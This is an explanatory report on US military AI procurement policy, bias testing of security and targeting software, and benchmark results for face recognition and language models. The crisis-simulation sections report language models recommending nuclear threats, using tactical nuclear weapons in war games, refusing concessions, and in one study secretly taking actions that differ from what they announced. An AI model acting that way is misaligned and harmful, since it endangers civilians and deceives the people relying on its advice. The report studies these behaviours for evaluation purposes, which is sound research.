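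Another clause tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies may do so for default, meaning the contractor failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The clause also covers subcontractors. Breaking Defense interpreted the clause as aimed at any company that tries to restrict the government's use of its AI, and at Anthropic in particular.

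That is probably the intention, but the clause is broader and never mentions usage limits. The policies it protects include reliability, rigorous testing and respect for civil liberties, so an agency could in principle use it against a company that kept delivering unreliable software.

| Type of limit | Who can enforce it | Likely effect of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | The supplier, if it learns of a breach | Repeated insistence may cost the company its contracts |
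| Refusal trained into the model | No one needs to act; the model declines | Allowed if officials know of it and accept it, but they may choose a model that refuses less |
| Withdrawal of service | The supplier, if it controls access | Barred for systems that troops depend on |

Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year when a relationship is necessary for national security. The memorandum lists operational needs, testing and sharing threat intelligence as possible grounds. The agency head must report each exception in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days, but need not report it to Congress or the public. The memorandum does not specify whether an agency may renew an exception.

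The National Security Agency was an obvious candidate for the waiver. Breaking Defense reported that the agency, which is part of DoD, was using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. Lin had noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. A waiver may be a practical way to keep a valuable tool while punishing its maker, but it weakens the claim that officials feared sabotage.

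### Who knows whether the model is good enough

The right to refuse a sale is much narrower than a right to direct a military. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help DoD move to another supplier, and in May its lawyer told the Washington court that the government could choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If the company claims only the right to refuse a sale, its position is hard to fault. Amodei was not elected, but neither were the makers of trucks or missiles, who may decline a contract.

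The difficulty grows when only a few companies make the most capable models. If they all adopted the same rule, they would be making national policy without a vote. If only one company sets a limit, it mainly changes which model DoD uses. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. If the company that refuses has the most reliable model, DoD could end up using a less reliable one for the same task.

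The government has the authority to accept a risk, but to do so responsibly it must know how large the risk is. A supplier has seen its model fail in thousands of tests that the customer never ran. DoD knows about the targets, the enemy's decoys and the people who will use the system, none of which a developer can easily reproduce. An official could use both kinds of knowledge by requiring suppliers to disclose known failures, then recording any decision to go ahead despite a warning. NSPM-11 does not require such disclosure.

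Neither side has published figures that would settle whether Claude could safely run a weapon. On 15 January, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the proposed limits, citing Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But Lin's account of the emails includes no error rate, and no public test shows how often Claude would choose the wrong target, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own assessment. Anthropic's caution is plausible, since a model that summarises intelligence well may still be bad at telling a farmer's truck from a military one.

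DoD has published even less. Its evaluators give each new version of Claude prompts that mimic real tasks and compare the answers with those of earlier models and of people, but the scores are not public. DefenseScoop asked the AI office whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before awarding the 2025 contracts, and did not get a full answer. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that is not a measure of how often it produces false positives.

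## How bias in a military or security system is measured

Software can have a low average false positive rate while making many of its mistakes about one small group of people. An overall error rate would not show this, even if DoD or its suppliers published one for every model, so testers calculate error rates separately for each group.

Suppose an army wants software that watches camera footage around its bases and flags people who are carrying weapons. Guards will look at the flagged people first, and may stop them or open fire. A bias test could go like this:

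1. Testers name the decision and the harm. Here a false flag could get an unarmed person shot, and a missed weapon could cost a guard's life.
2. They choose groups that the software might treat differently, such as women in loose robes, farmers with long tools, people in wheelchairs or residents of one province.
3. They collect footage of armed and unarmed people from each group, in the same light and at the same distance. Someone who knows who was really armed labels it.
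4. They run the software and calculate its false positives and missed weapons for each group.
5. If the rates differ, they look for the cause, for example by filming the same actor in different clothes.
6. They correct the fault with better footage, new labels or a different setting, or they rule out the use in which it occurs.
7. They test again on new footage, because the corrected software may have learned the old examples and still fail on others.

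Testing each group in the same light and at the same distance helps testers find the cause of a difference in error rates, but it can hide part of the harm. If farmers usually pass the base at dusk, when the camera works badly, they are wrongly flagged more often than office workers who pass at noon. To measure that risk, testers would also need to compare the groups under each group's usual conditions.

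Suppose the test produces these results:

| Group | Unarmed people | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| B | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
| Both | 12,000 | 180 | 1.5% |

The overall rate of 1.5% does not show the fourfold difference between the groups, because most of the people in the test belong to group A. Group B makes up one in six of the unarmed people but receives 44% of the false flags. A smaller group would affect the overall rate even less. If the test included only 200 unarmed people from group B, and their rate were still 4%, the overall rate would be about 1.1%.

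### Where bias comes from

In a 2024 background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun traced bias to society, to developers' choices about data and algorithms, and to how people use a system. Many of the military examples here come from SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), which followed a workshop with 15 experts.

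The most familiar cause of bias is thin or skewed training data. Software trained without images of people in wheelchairs may not detect them. Labels can also be wrong. If the people who label footage treat groups of young men with guns as fighters, the software may flag hunters, or wedding guests firing into the air. A test that uses the same labels will not reveal the mistake, because the software's output will match them.

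Developers often rely on proxies, measurable signs of something they cannot observe directly. Long before they used AI, armed forces assumed that men of a certain age in a certain place were lawful targets. Software might treat prepaid phones as a sign of membership in an armed group, although in some communities many civilians use them. Phone activity is also a poor proxy for civilian presence where few people own phones. Deleting sex or ethnicity from the data does not prevent bias, because software can infer either from dress, movement or contacts.

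The decision threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in flags. The software at the base might give each person a score from 0 to 1 and flag everyone above 0.8. If long tools raise many unarmed farmers' scores to just above 0.8, farmers will receive far more false flags than other people. A threshold of 0.9 would prevent many of these false flags, but the software would also miss more weapons. A separate threshold for farmers would work only if the software could tell who is a farmer.

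Users can add their own bias. Guards might double-check flags on people who look like them but act immediately on flags on others, so testers should also count how many people from each group the guards stop. If the software learns from the guards' decisions, it may reproduce their bias.

Even a good bias test goes out of date as the population changes during a war. Civilians change their movements, and the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30%, according to SIPRI. A system that recognised the population well at the start of the war may recognise it poorly two years later.

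### How many examples a test needs

An error-free test can still leave a lot of doubt about software's true error rate. If software makes no errors in N independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that that rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/N), according to a presentation on false matches from the US standards institute, NIST (2015). For 300 trials, the limit is about 1%, because software with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting all 300 right.

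| Independent trials without an error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation applies to each group separately. Suppose testers try the software on 300 unarmed people from group A and 30 from group B, and it makes no mistakes. They might report a perfect score on 330 people, but the true error rate for group B could still be over 9%. Dividing people into smaller categories quickly increases the number of trials needed. Five provinces, two sexes and three age bands make 30 combinations, and supporting a 1% limit on the error rate for each would take 9,000 trials without a mistake.

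The trials must also be independent. Three hundred frames of one man walking past a camera are closer to one trial than to 300, because whatever confuses the software in one frame probably confuses it in the next. When testers check many groups, some will do well by luck. If the true error rate were 1% in each of 20 groups, about one group, on average, would get through 300 trials without an error.

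### When fairness measures conflict

Testers can reach opposite conclusions about bias from the same results, depending on which rate they compare. Suppose software meant to identify armed people flags 90% of armed people and 2% of unarmed people in each of two districts. One person in ten is armed in the border district, and one in a hundred in the farming district. Testers who compare the share of unarmed people flagged will find no difference between the districts. Testers who compare the share of flagged people who are unarmed will find a large one, about 17% in the border district and 69% in the farming district.

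| Per 1,000 people | Border district | Farming district |
|---|---|---|
| Armed | 100 | 10 |
| Armed and flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Unarmed and flagged | 18 | about 20 |
| Precision | 83% | 31% |

More than two-thirds of the software's flags in the farming district are wrong, even though the false positive rates are equal across the districts. Targets are rarer in the farming district, which lowers precision, as it did for the truck software.

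Better engineering can shrink this gap but cannot close it unless it eliminates false positives. To reach 83% precision in the farming district and still find nine of the ten armed people, the software would need a false positive rate there of about 0.2%. Unarmed people in the border district would then be 11 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the farming district.

An army therefore has to decide which measure to equalise. The false positive rate is the better measure of how safe unarmed residents are, because it is the chance that any one of them will be wrongly flagged. Precision is more useful to the guards, who should demand much more confirmation in the farming district before they act.

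### Testing language models by changing one detail

Testers can check whether a person in a video had a rifle, but they often cannot say what advice a language model should have given in a crisis. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses no answer key. It takes 400 scenarios about unnamed actors and inserts different countries where possible, producing 66,473 questions. This method can show that a model recommends force more readily for one country than for another, but not which recommendation was wise.

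The same approach works for people. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 15 emergency calls. For instance, one version of a call about a street fight described a Black man, and the other mentioned no race. Eleven models each assigned every version one of five police priority levels, 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese.

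That makes 19,800 answers, but the 30 repeats are far from 30 independent trials, because the researchers switched off the models' randomness and varied only the caller's opening and closing words, using ten pairs of phrases. Comparing "Black man" with no description also mixes the effect of race with the effect of extra detail. A third version with a white man could separate the two. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swaps names to look for gender bias in hospital triage, which has a similar drawback because a name can also suggest ethnicity, age or class.

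*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses stronger controls in a test on the law of war. Each scenario describes one country harming another, and a second version swaps the two countries but keeps the year, the invented place names and all other facts the same. The model being tested classifies the act under the law, rates its severity and argues for each side. Another model scores how much its answers to the two versions differ in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame.

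Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the researchers also measured how much answers vary without country bias. They used pairs of fictional countries, pairs of real countries without recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and prompts in which only the opening sentence changed. Their main measure of country bias is how much more the answers differ than they do for the fictional and peaceful pairs. Because the scoring model might itself be biased, they repeated some of the scoring with the countries' names hidden and had two people rate 50 pairs of answers.

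Models can also favour whichever option comes first. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, guarded against this by reversing the order of the countries and by asking both which acted "more justifiably" and which acted "less justifiably". A model with a real preference should choose a different country for each question. Only 31 of their 79 scenarios met their main standard of consistency, which suggests that researchers who omit such checks could easily mistake noise for bias. They also compared models before and after post-training, when developers shape a model's behaviour, and traced much of the country bias to that stage.

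A model's answers to single questions may not predict how it behaves as a crisis develops. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models in three regions and counted the civilian targets they chose. This method is more realistic, but the study averages only ten runs per model in each region. A model that chose no civilian targets in ten runs might still choose them in a quarter of all runs.

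Equal treatment may not be the right standard for countries. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) argue in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* that an unbiased model should describe each country as it really behaves. In one test, a model votes on behalf of a country on 66 draft resolutions that the UN Security Council did not adopt, and they compare its votes with the country's real votes. This standard suits forecasting, where a model should know that some governments veto more than others, but not legal advice on an attack, where the same act should get the same assessment whoever commits it.

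### What makes defence harder

Most civilian researchers can publish their test data or invite others to repeat the test, but an army may have to keep its footage secret, and a supplier may refuse to disclose its model's training data. Some officials told SIPRI they would never buy a system without access to its training data, though it is unclear how many governments would insist on this.

Armies often have little data on the people it is most important to identify correctly, such as those who are surrendering. Surrender is rare and seldom filmed, and the gesture varies between cultures. A weapon that recognises only two raised arms could attack someone who is surrendering in another way. Testers could film actors, but the actors would perform only the gestures the testers already know. Collecting more data on local people would help, but it would require more surveillance of them.

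Traits such as age and sex may also help software find more fighters, because in many wars most fighters are young men. But even if nine in ten fighters are young men, most young men may be civilians, and software that uses these traits would put all young men at greater risk.

The correct answer is also often unknown. An army can measure bias in weapon detection before it uses the software, because testers can hand out real and dummy rifles and film who carries which. They cannot stage membership of an armed group, so those labels usually come from intelligence analysts, whose assumptions may be the source of the bias. Bias testing before deployment is therefore much more convincing for software that recognises objects than for software that judges who is an enemy.

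### When bias breaks the law of war

SIPRI uses "bias" to mean an unintentional tendency towards or against certain people that is "systemic and unfair". The law of war does not mention bias, but SIPRI says it can lead to violations of existing rules. If software mistakes civilians for targets, an army may violate the rule of distinction or its duty to verify targets. If software overlooks civilians, a commander may underestimate the harm and launch a disproportionate attack.

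Bias alone does not prove a violation. Much depends on whether the attackers could reasonably have foreseen the bias and what they did about it. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) therefore particularly emphasizes the duty to take precautions in attack, which an army can breach through negligence. In SIPRI's view, users breach this duty if they act on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias and checking the target further.

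Test results would therefore matter legally. Once an army knows that false flags are four times as common in group B, it can foresee those mistakes and would struggle to defend guards who treat every flag alike. This might tempt an army not to test, but if negligence is enough for a breach, an army that could have tested has a weak excuse for not knowing.

Lawyers disagree about how freely armies may choose proxies for identifying targets. Some experts told SIPRI that very general target profiles are hard to reconcile with the individual assessment that the principle of distinction requires. Others thought the law gives armies broad discretion over what to look for. SIPRI concludes that this discretion does not allow armies to use an unreasonable criterion that causes foreseeable and systematic errors. Error rates by group would be good evidence of such errors.

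In the law of war, the rule closest to a ban on discrimination prohibits "adverse distinction" based on race, sex, religion and similar criteria. It clearly protects prisoners and other people in an army's power, but states have not settled whether it covers targeting. If it does, using software that regularly leaves a minority out of its civilian counts could break this rule as well as the rule of proportionality.

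Most of the experts SIPRI consulted favoured limits similar to the ICRC's on what autonomous weapons may target and where they may be used, partly because software is most prone to bias when it has to interpret human behaviour.

### Whether fairness measures belong in war

A commander might object that fairness measures come from hiring and lending, where people should have equal chances, while war requires armies to treat people differently. On this view, if more fighters come from one group, software should flag more of its members, and forcing it to flag every group at the same rate could protect the enemy.

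The software flags 108 people in 1,000 in the border district and about 29 in 1,000 in the farming district, mostly because more people in the border district are armed. Equalising these rates would mean ignoring armed people in the border district or flagging more unarmed people in the farming district, which is a good argument against requiring equal flagging rates.

This argument is much weaker against comparing false positive rates, because that comparison covers only unarmed people. The law of war requires armies to distinguish people by their status or conduct. An unarmed farmer in group B has done no more to become a target than one in group A, so a fourfold difference in their risk serves no military purpose. Bias also harms soldiers, because software trained only on images of male fighters may miss female ones.

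Equal error rates are still a poor goal on their own. An army could close the gap by making the software worse for group A, which would raise that group's false flags from 100 to 400 and help nobody. A maximum error rate for every group would be more sensible, but meeting it could make the software miss more people who are armed. Suppose a higher threshold cut group B's false positive rate to 1% but made the software miss 25 in 100 armed members of the group instead of 10. The commander might reasonably keep the lower threshold and require guards to check a second camera before acting on a flag.

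## What bias tests have found

The largest public bias tests cover face recognition, because governments hold millions of photographs of people whose age, sex and country of birth they know. Tests of language models are newer, and the largest now collect hundreds of thousands of answers. Hardly any results are public for software that classifies people or objects as military targets.

### Face recognition

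Face recognition software compares two photographs and reports a match if their similarity score is above a threshold. A passport gate compares the traveller only with the passport photo, while a watchlist camera compares each passer-by with everyone on a list. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports NIST's tests of 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. In the good-quality application photos, false positives were most common among people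 from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had higher false positive rates than men, and children and old people had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

These gaps are avoidable. A few very accurate watchlist-style algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data explains part of the pattern.

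NIST has kept testing since then, and large gaps remain. Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives these averages for the ten best algorithms in NIST's one-to-one tests of March 2025:

| Groups compared | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans | about 23 |
| Women to men | about 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20–35 | about 2.9 |

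The gaps are wider for people who belong to several of the affected groups. The top algorithm wrongly matched different West African women over 65 in about 1 in 50 comparisons, 358 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

The watchlist-style results, which NIST updated in December 2025, come from a separate experiment. NIST searched for 654,431 people in a database of 349,746, divided into eight groups by sex and region of birth. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* highlights one algorithm whose false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. At the threshold used, it wrongly matched 0.2% of Eastern European women, so its rate for East Asian women was about 40%. Another algorithm's rate for every group was no more than three times its rate for Eastern European women.

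Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which contained more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had more chances to resemble somebody in it. Adjusting for this leaves a roughly 60-fold gap, if the software compares faces one pair at a time. An agency with a different database would get different figures, so it can use NIST's results to choose between algorithms but not to predict its own error rates.

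#### Whether the gaps are shrinking

Face recognition has improved a great deal overall. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best algorithms in NIST's one-to-one tests missed a third as many correct matches in 2025 as in 2020. But NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false positive rate, so improvement appears in these results as fewer misses. The false positives may still fall mostly on the same people.

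A buyer can instead use the improvement to raise the threshold until even the worst-affected group has few false positives, as NIST recommends. This used to mean missing many correct matches. By March 2026, the best algorithm for comparing mugshots could be set to make one false match in a million comparisons and still miss only one correct match in 500. With poor photographs, an algorithm set to the same false match rate would miss more correct matches.

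The ratios are noisy for small groups, such as West African women over 65. Differences between countries' cameras can also distort them, as can visa photos filed under the wrong name, which can look like false matches. The chief scientist of a face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that the gap between racial groups is only about 1.5-fold in practice, but the company has an interest in a low figure, and the estimate came from a private conversation rather than a published test. NIST's photos are better than most surveillance footage. The gaps appear even in good photos, and nobody has properly established whether worse photos widen or narrow them.

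#### Borders and watchlists

At a passport gate, a false negative usually means a delay and a second attempt, while a false positive lets an impostor through. A high false positive rate for one group is therefore a security problem as well as a fairness problem, because it makes passports borrowed from people in that group easier to use.

False positives in a watchlist search mostly harm bystanders, because almost nobody who walks past the camera is on the list. In a hypothetical example from NIST, the list has 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. Because the software compares each woman who walks past with all 20,000 women on the list, about 18% of women who are not on it trigger an alarm, compared with 0.8% of men.

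The danger is different when an investigator asks for, say, the 50 faces closest to a photograph. The software returns 50 candidates even if the right person is not in the database, so avoiding a misidentification depends on how well the investigator rejects the wrong ones.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the face search that police run on their national database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At a low threshold, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Nothing required the police to act on these findings. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the order after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

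### DoD's own exercises

DoD's AI office, CDAO, has paid outsiders to look for bias. In its first "bias bounty", which ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024, participants searched open-source chatbots for bias that could matter in DoD's work, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). CDAO said a second bounty would soon follow. Public sources do not include detailed results from the first or confirm that the second took place.

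More is known about a military medicine exercise that CDAO ran with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts used fictional patients to test how three popular language models summarised clinical notes and answered medical questions. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. A DoD spokesperson confirmed that some of the biases related to demographics but gave few details, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025). DoD also withheld the names of the models.

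The number 800 is hard to interpret because participants were looking for failures and DoD did not publish how many questions they asked. Nobody outside DoD can therefore calculate an error rate or compare groups. An exercise like this is good for discovering unexpected kinds of failure, but a controlled test must then measure how often they happen.

In January 2025, DoD said the exercise would lead to benchmark datasets for judging future vendors, and that CDAO was writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run similar exercises. Neither the datasets nor the playbook appears to be public, and the available sources contain no announcement of a later exercise of this kind. DoD also promised to apply the risk practices required by the 2024 rules on national security AI to the two medical tools if it fielded them and the rules covered them. NSPM-11 has since repealed those rules.

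### Language models and escalation

Tests of the advice language models give in a crisis can reveal two problems. A model may recommend force too readily for every government, or more readily for some governments than for others. Only the second is country bias, but a commander has reason to worry about both.

The early evidence on escalation came from a war game in which five language models, now several generations old, made decisions for invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human feedback.

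The 2025 Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark has 100 scenarios on each of four subjects: escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In a typical scenario, a government is unhappy with a border treaty and can either accept it or send troops into the disputed area. Jensen and colleagues found that Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) added DeepSeek V3 to the comparison and found that it belonged with the more aggressive group. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, the larger version of Llama was among the more restrained models, so two models from the same developer can give quite different advice.

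*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test, on nuclear policy. Eight models each answered 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. They recommended one of the two nuclear options in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers.

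The models were also inconsistent. They answered each crisis prompt five times, with only the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, a model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options across the five answers. A planner who asked once could easily mistake a chance answer for one the model would give consistently.

#### Longer crises

Models may behave differently when a crisis lasts several turns and an opponent can respond. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

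| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Games in which it reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 started two all-out wars, both because the game occasionally made a player's action more extreme than intended, to represent accidents. But in both cases the model had already chosen a very aggressive action. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. None of the models ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing.

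GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, almost never recommended nuclear use in the multiple-choice test but used nuclear weapons in most of its games. Some of the difference arises because a game gives a model many turns on which it could use them. The games also had opponents who bluffed and scenarios in which time ran out. A reassuring score on single questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model would advise a commander through a long crisis.

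Payne's results have limits too. Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so one game changes its percentages by about seven points. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways from those without. A model that identifies the scenario as a game may take risks that it would not recommend to a real government.

### Differences between countries

In the 2025 foreign policy benchmark, the models often gave less aggressive advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain in comparable situations. An American official using one of these models might therefore receive more aggressive advice than a Chinese official who asked the same question.

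The nuclear benchmark showed the opposite pattern for the United States. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 10% of answers when advising the United States, the lowest rate among the nine nuclear-armed states. The rate was 20% for Pakistan and 31% for North Korea. The results did not divide neatly between Western and other countries, since France ranked close to Russia, and China just below Britain.

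The two findings can both be true, because one benchmark covers many uses of force, while the other counts only nuclear threats and strikes and was run on newer models. But the findings show that a developer who measures country bias once and corrects for it cannot assume that the correction works for other decisions.

It is also unclear how much of the difference is a fault. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and China has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned that policy. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias because they have no neutral standard for how often each state should make nuclear threats. They also cannot tell whether the models are more aggressive than people, because they have no expert answers to the same questions.

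The differences could still mislead analysts who ask a model to play North Korea in a war game. If the model makes nuclear threats more often than North Korea would, they could recommend a pre-emptive step against an attack that North Korea was not planning. If it makes them less often, the analysts could be unprepared. An agency could check for this by comparing the model's choices with those of North Korea specialists.

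The closest public test of targeting is Drinkall's set of simulated crises. In every region, all three models selected dual-use targets, such as infrastructure that serves both civilians and the military. The choice of model predicted legal and moral risk better than the region did, and regional differences were rarely statistically significant. But the study was small enough to have missed a moderate bias.

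### Where no public test exists

No published test appears to measure whether military target-recognition software makes more mistakes about men of military age, women, children or disabled people. SIPRI's experts described how such mistakes could arise, but did not measure them. Journalists have reported an error rate of about 10% for Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants, but have not broken that rate down by group.

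The face recognition results are a poor substitute for bias tests of targeting systems. They show how often software confuses one woman with another, but a targeting system might instead fail to detect a woman or mistake what she is carrying for a weapon. NIST's current watchlist-style test also leaves out children.

Research on self-driving cars is more relevant to the problem of overlooking civilians. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detection programs and found that the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Drones film from other angles and heights, so the figure may not apply to them. But a commander who relies on similar software to count civilians near a target should want to know whether it undercounts children.

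| What a tester might want to know | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Whether software confuses adults' faces in good photographs | Extensive, from NIST |
| Whether it does so in drone or battlefield footage, by group | None found |
| Whether it mistakes unarmed people for armed ones, by sex, age or disability | None found |
| Whether it wrongly labels people as members of an armed group, by age or sex | None found |
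| Whether commercial language models advise countries differently | Several studies |
| Whether the versions that DoD has customised do the same | None found |

Armed forces may have done some of these tests in secret. They have good reasons to hide exactly which disguises defeat a system, but those reasons apply less to a statement that its false positive rate was below a given limit for every group.

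### How the results bear on the four views

As supporters of fast adoption argue, newer software can reduce errors for all groups, including the worst affected. But gaps between groups remain, so buying the latest version does not replace a bias test. Many of these tests can run automatically, with little delay. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, which strongly supports using AI in national security, recommends them as standard practice.

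NIST's voluntary tests have produced detailed public comparisons for years, and NIST reports that some developers have reduced their gaps since 2019. But companies can decline to take part, and buyers can ignore the results or choose a risky threshold. Voluntary testing has done even less for military systems, because DoD has published neither error rates nor the benchmarks it promised. To be useful, a law would have to cover both whether officials run the test and what they do with a bad result.

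The case for having a human decide is strongest where bias is hardest to measure, as with software that judges whether someone belongs to an armed group. Language models' inconsistency on nuclear questions is also a reason to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. It does not show that people would be less biased, because neither nuclear study tested people on the same scenarios.

Results vary widely between models, so suppliers have a reason to restrict uses for which their own model does badly. But a company's general reputation for caution is not enough for a buyer to rely on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the multiple-choice benchmark, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of its 14 simulated games. A buyer would need results for the exact version and task, and suppliers could publish far more of these results than they do.

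## Why performance in the field differs from performance on benchmarks

Test results predict performance in war only as far as the test resembled war, even when they cover the exact version and task. A benchmark is a fixed set of images or questions with known answers, which testers use to compare systems. In the field, the weather changes, the enemy hides, records go out of date and users use the software for new tasks, and the benchmark score doesn't measure how well the system handles these changes.

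### Unfamiliar angles, weather and equipment

Image-recognition software learns which visual patterns go with which labels. Those links may not hold when the images it receives in use differ from the ones it learned from, a problem researchers call distribution shift.

An experimental US Air Force program failed in this way in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing at an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

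Simpson worried more about the program's confidence than about its low accuracy, with good reason. If a unit tells its analysts to trust any flag with a confidence score above 80%, they will accept the mistakes of a program like this one. Software learns its confidence from the same images as its answers, so unfamiliar conditions can make both unreliable. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is not clear which change made the program perform worse.

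The usual remedy for poor field performance is more training data, but an army can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side. A single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, the DoD programme behind the Maven Smart System. Maven's algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In 2021–22, DoD started with more than 1,500 algorithms and kept only about two dozen for use in Ukraine, which suggests that few suited the conditions there.

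Press figures from 2024 give a rough measure of the gap. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow, according to The Kyiv Independent, which cited Bloomberg. The figures don't include the soldiers' score in snow, so the comparison may overstate their advantage. There is also no false positive rate, so it is unclear how often the algorithms mistook other objects for tanks. The software has changed a lot since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to its current performance.

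### Rare targets

Precision can fall sharply in the field even if the software works as well as it did in testing. In the truck example, it fell from 75% to 21% when targets became ten times rarer. The drop between a benchmark and the field can be far larger, because testers often use about as many targets as non-targets to have enough of each.

Suppose a detector finds 95% of targets and correctly ignores 95% of other objects (its specificity), so its false positive rate is 5%. On a test set with 1,000 targets and 1,000 other objects, it flags 950 targets and 50 other objects, so its precision is 95%.

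Suppose a drone passes over 100,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. The detector finds 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 4,995 of the other 99,900 objects, or 5%. Only 95 of its 5,090 flags are right, a precision of about 2%.

If p is the share of objects that are targets, d the share of targets the detector finds and f its false positive rate, then:

precision = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

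| Share of objects that are targets | Precision | False flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 526 |

To regain 95% precision where one object in 1,000 is a target, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.005%, roughly a thousand times lower than before. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, testers would have to show the detector about 60,000 independent non-targets without any false flags.

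A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Another independent detector with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged objects, would raise precision from 2% to about 27%, and a third would raise it to 87%. But three programs trained on similar images will tend to make the same mistakes, as will an analyst looking at the same blurred frame.

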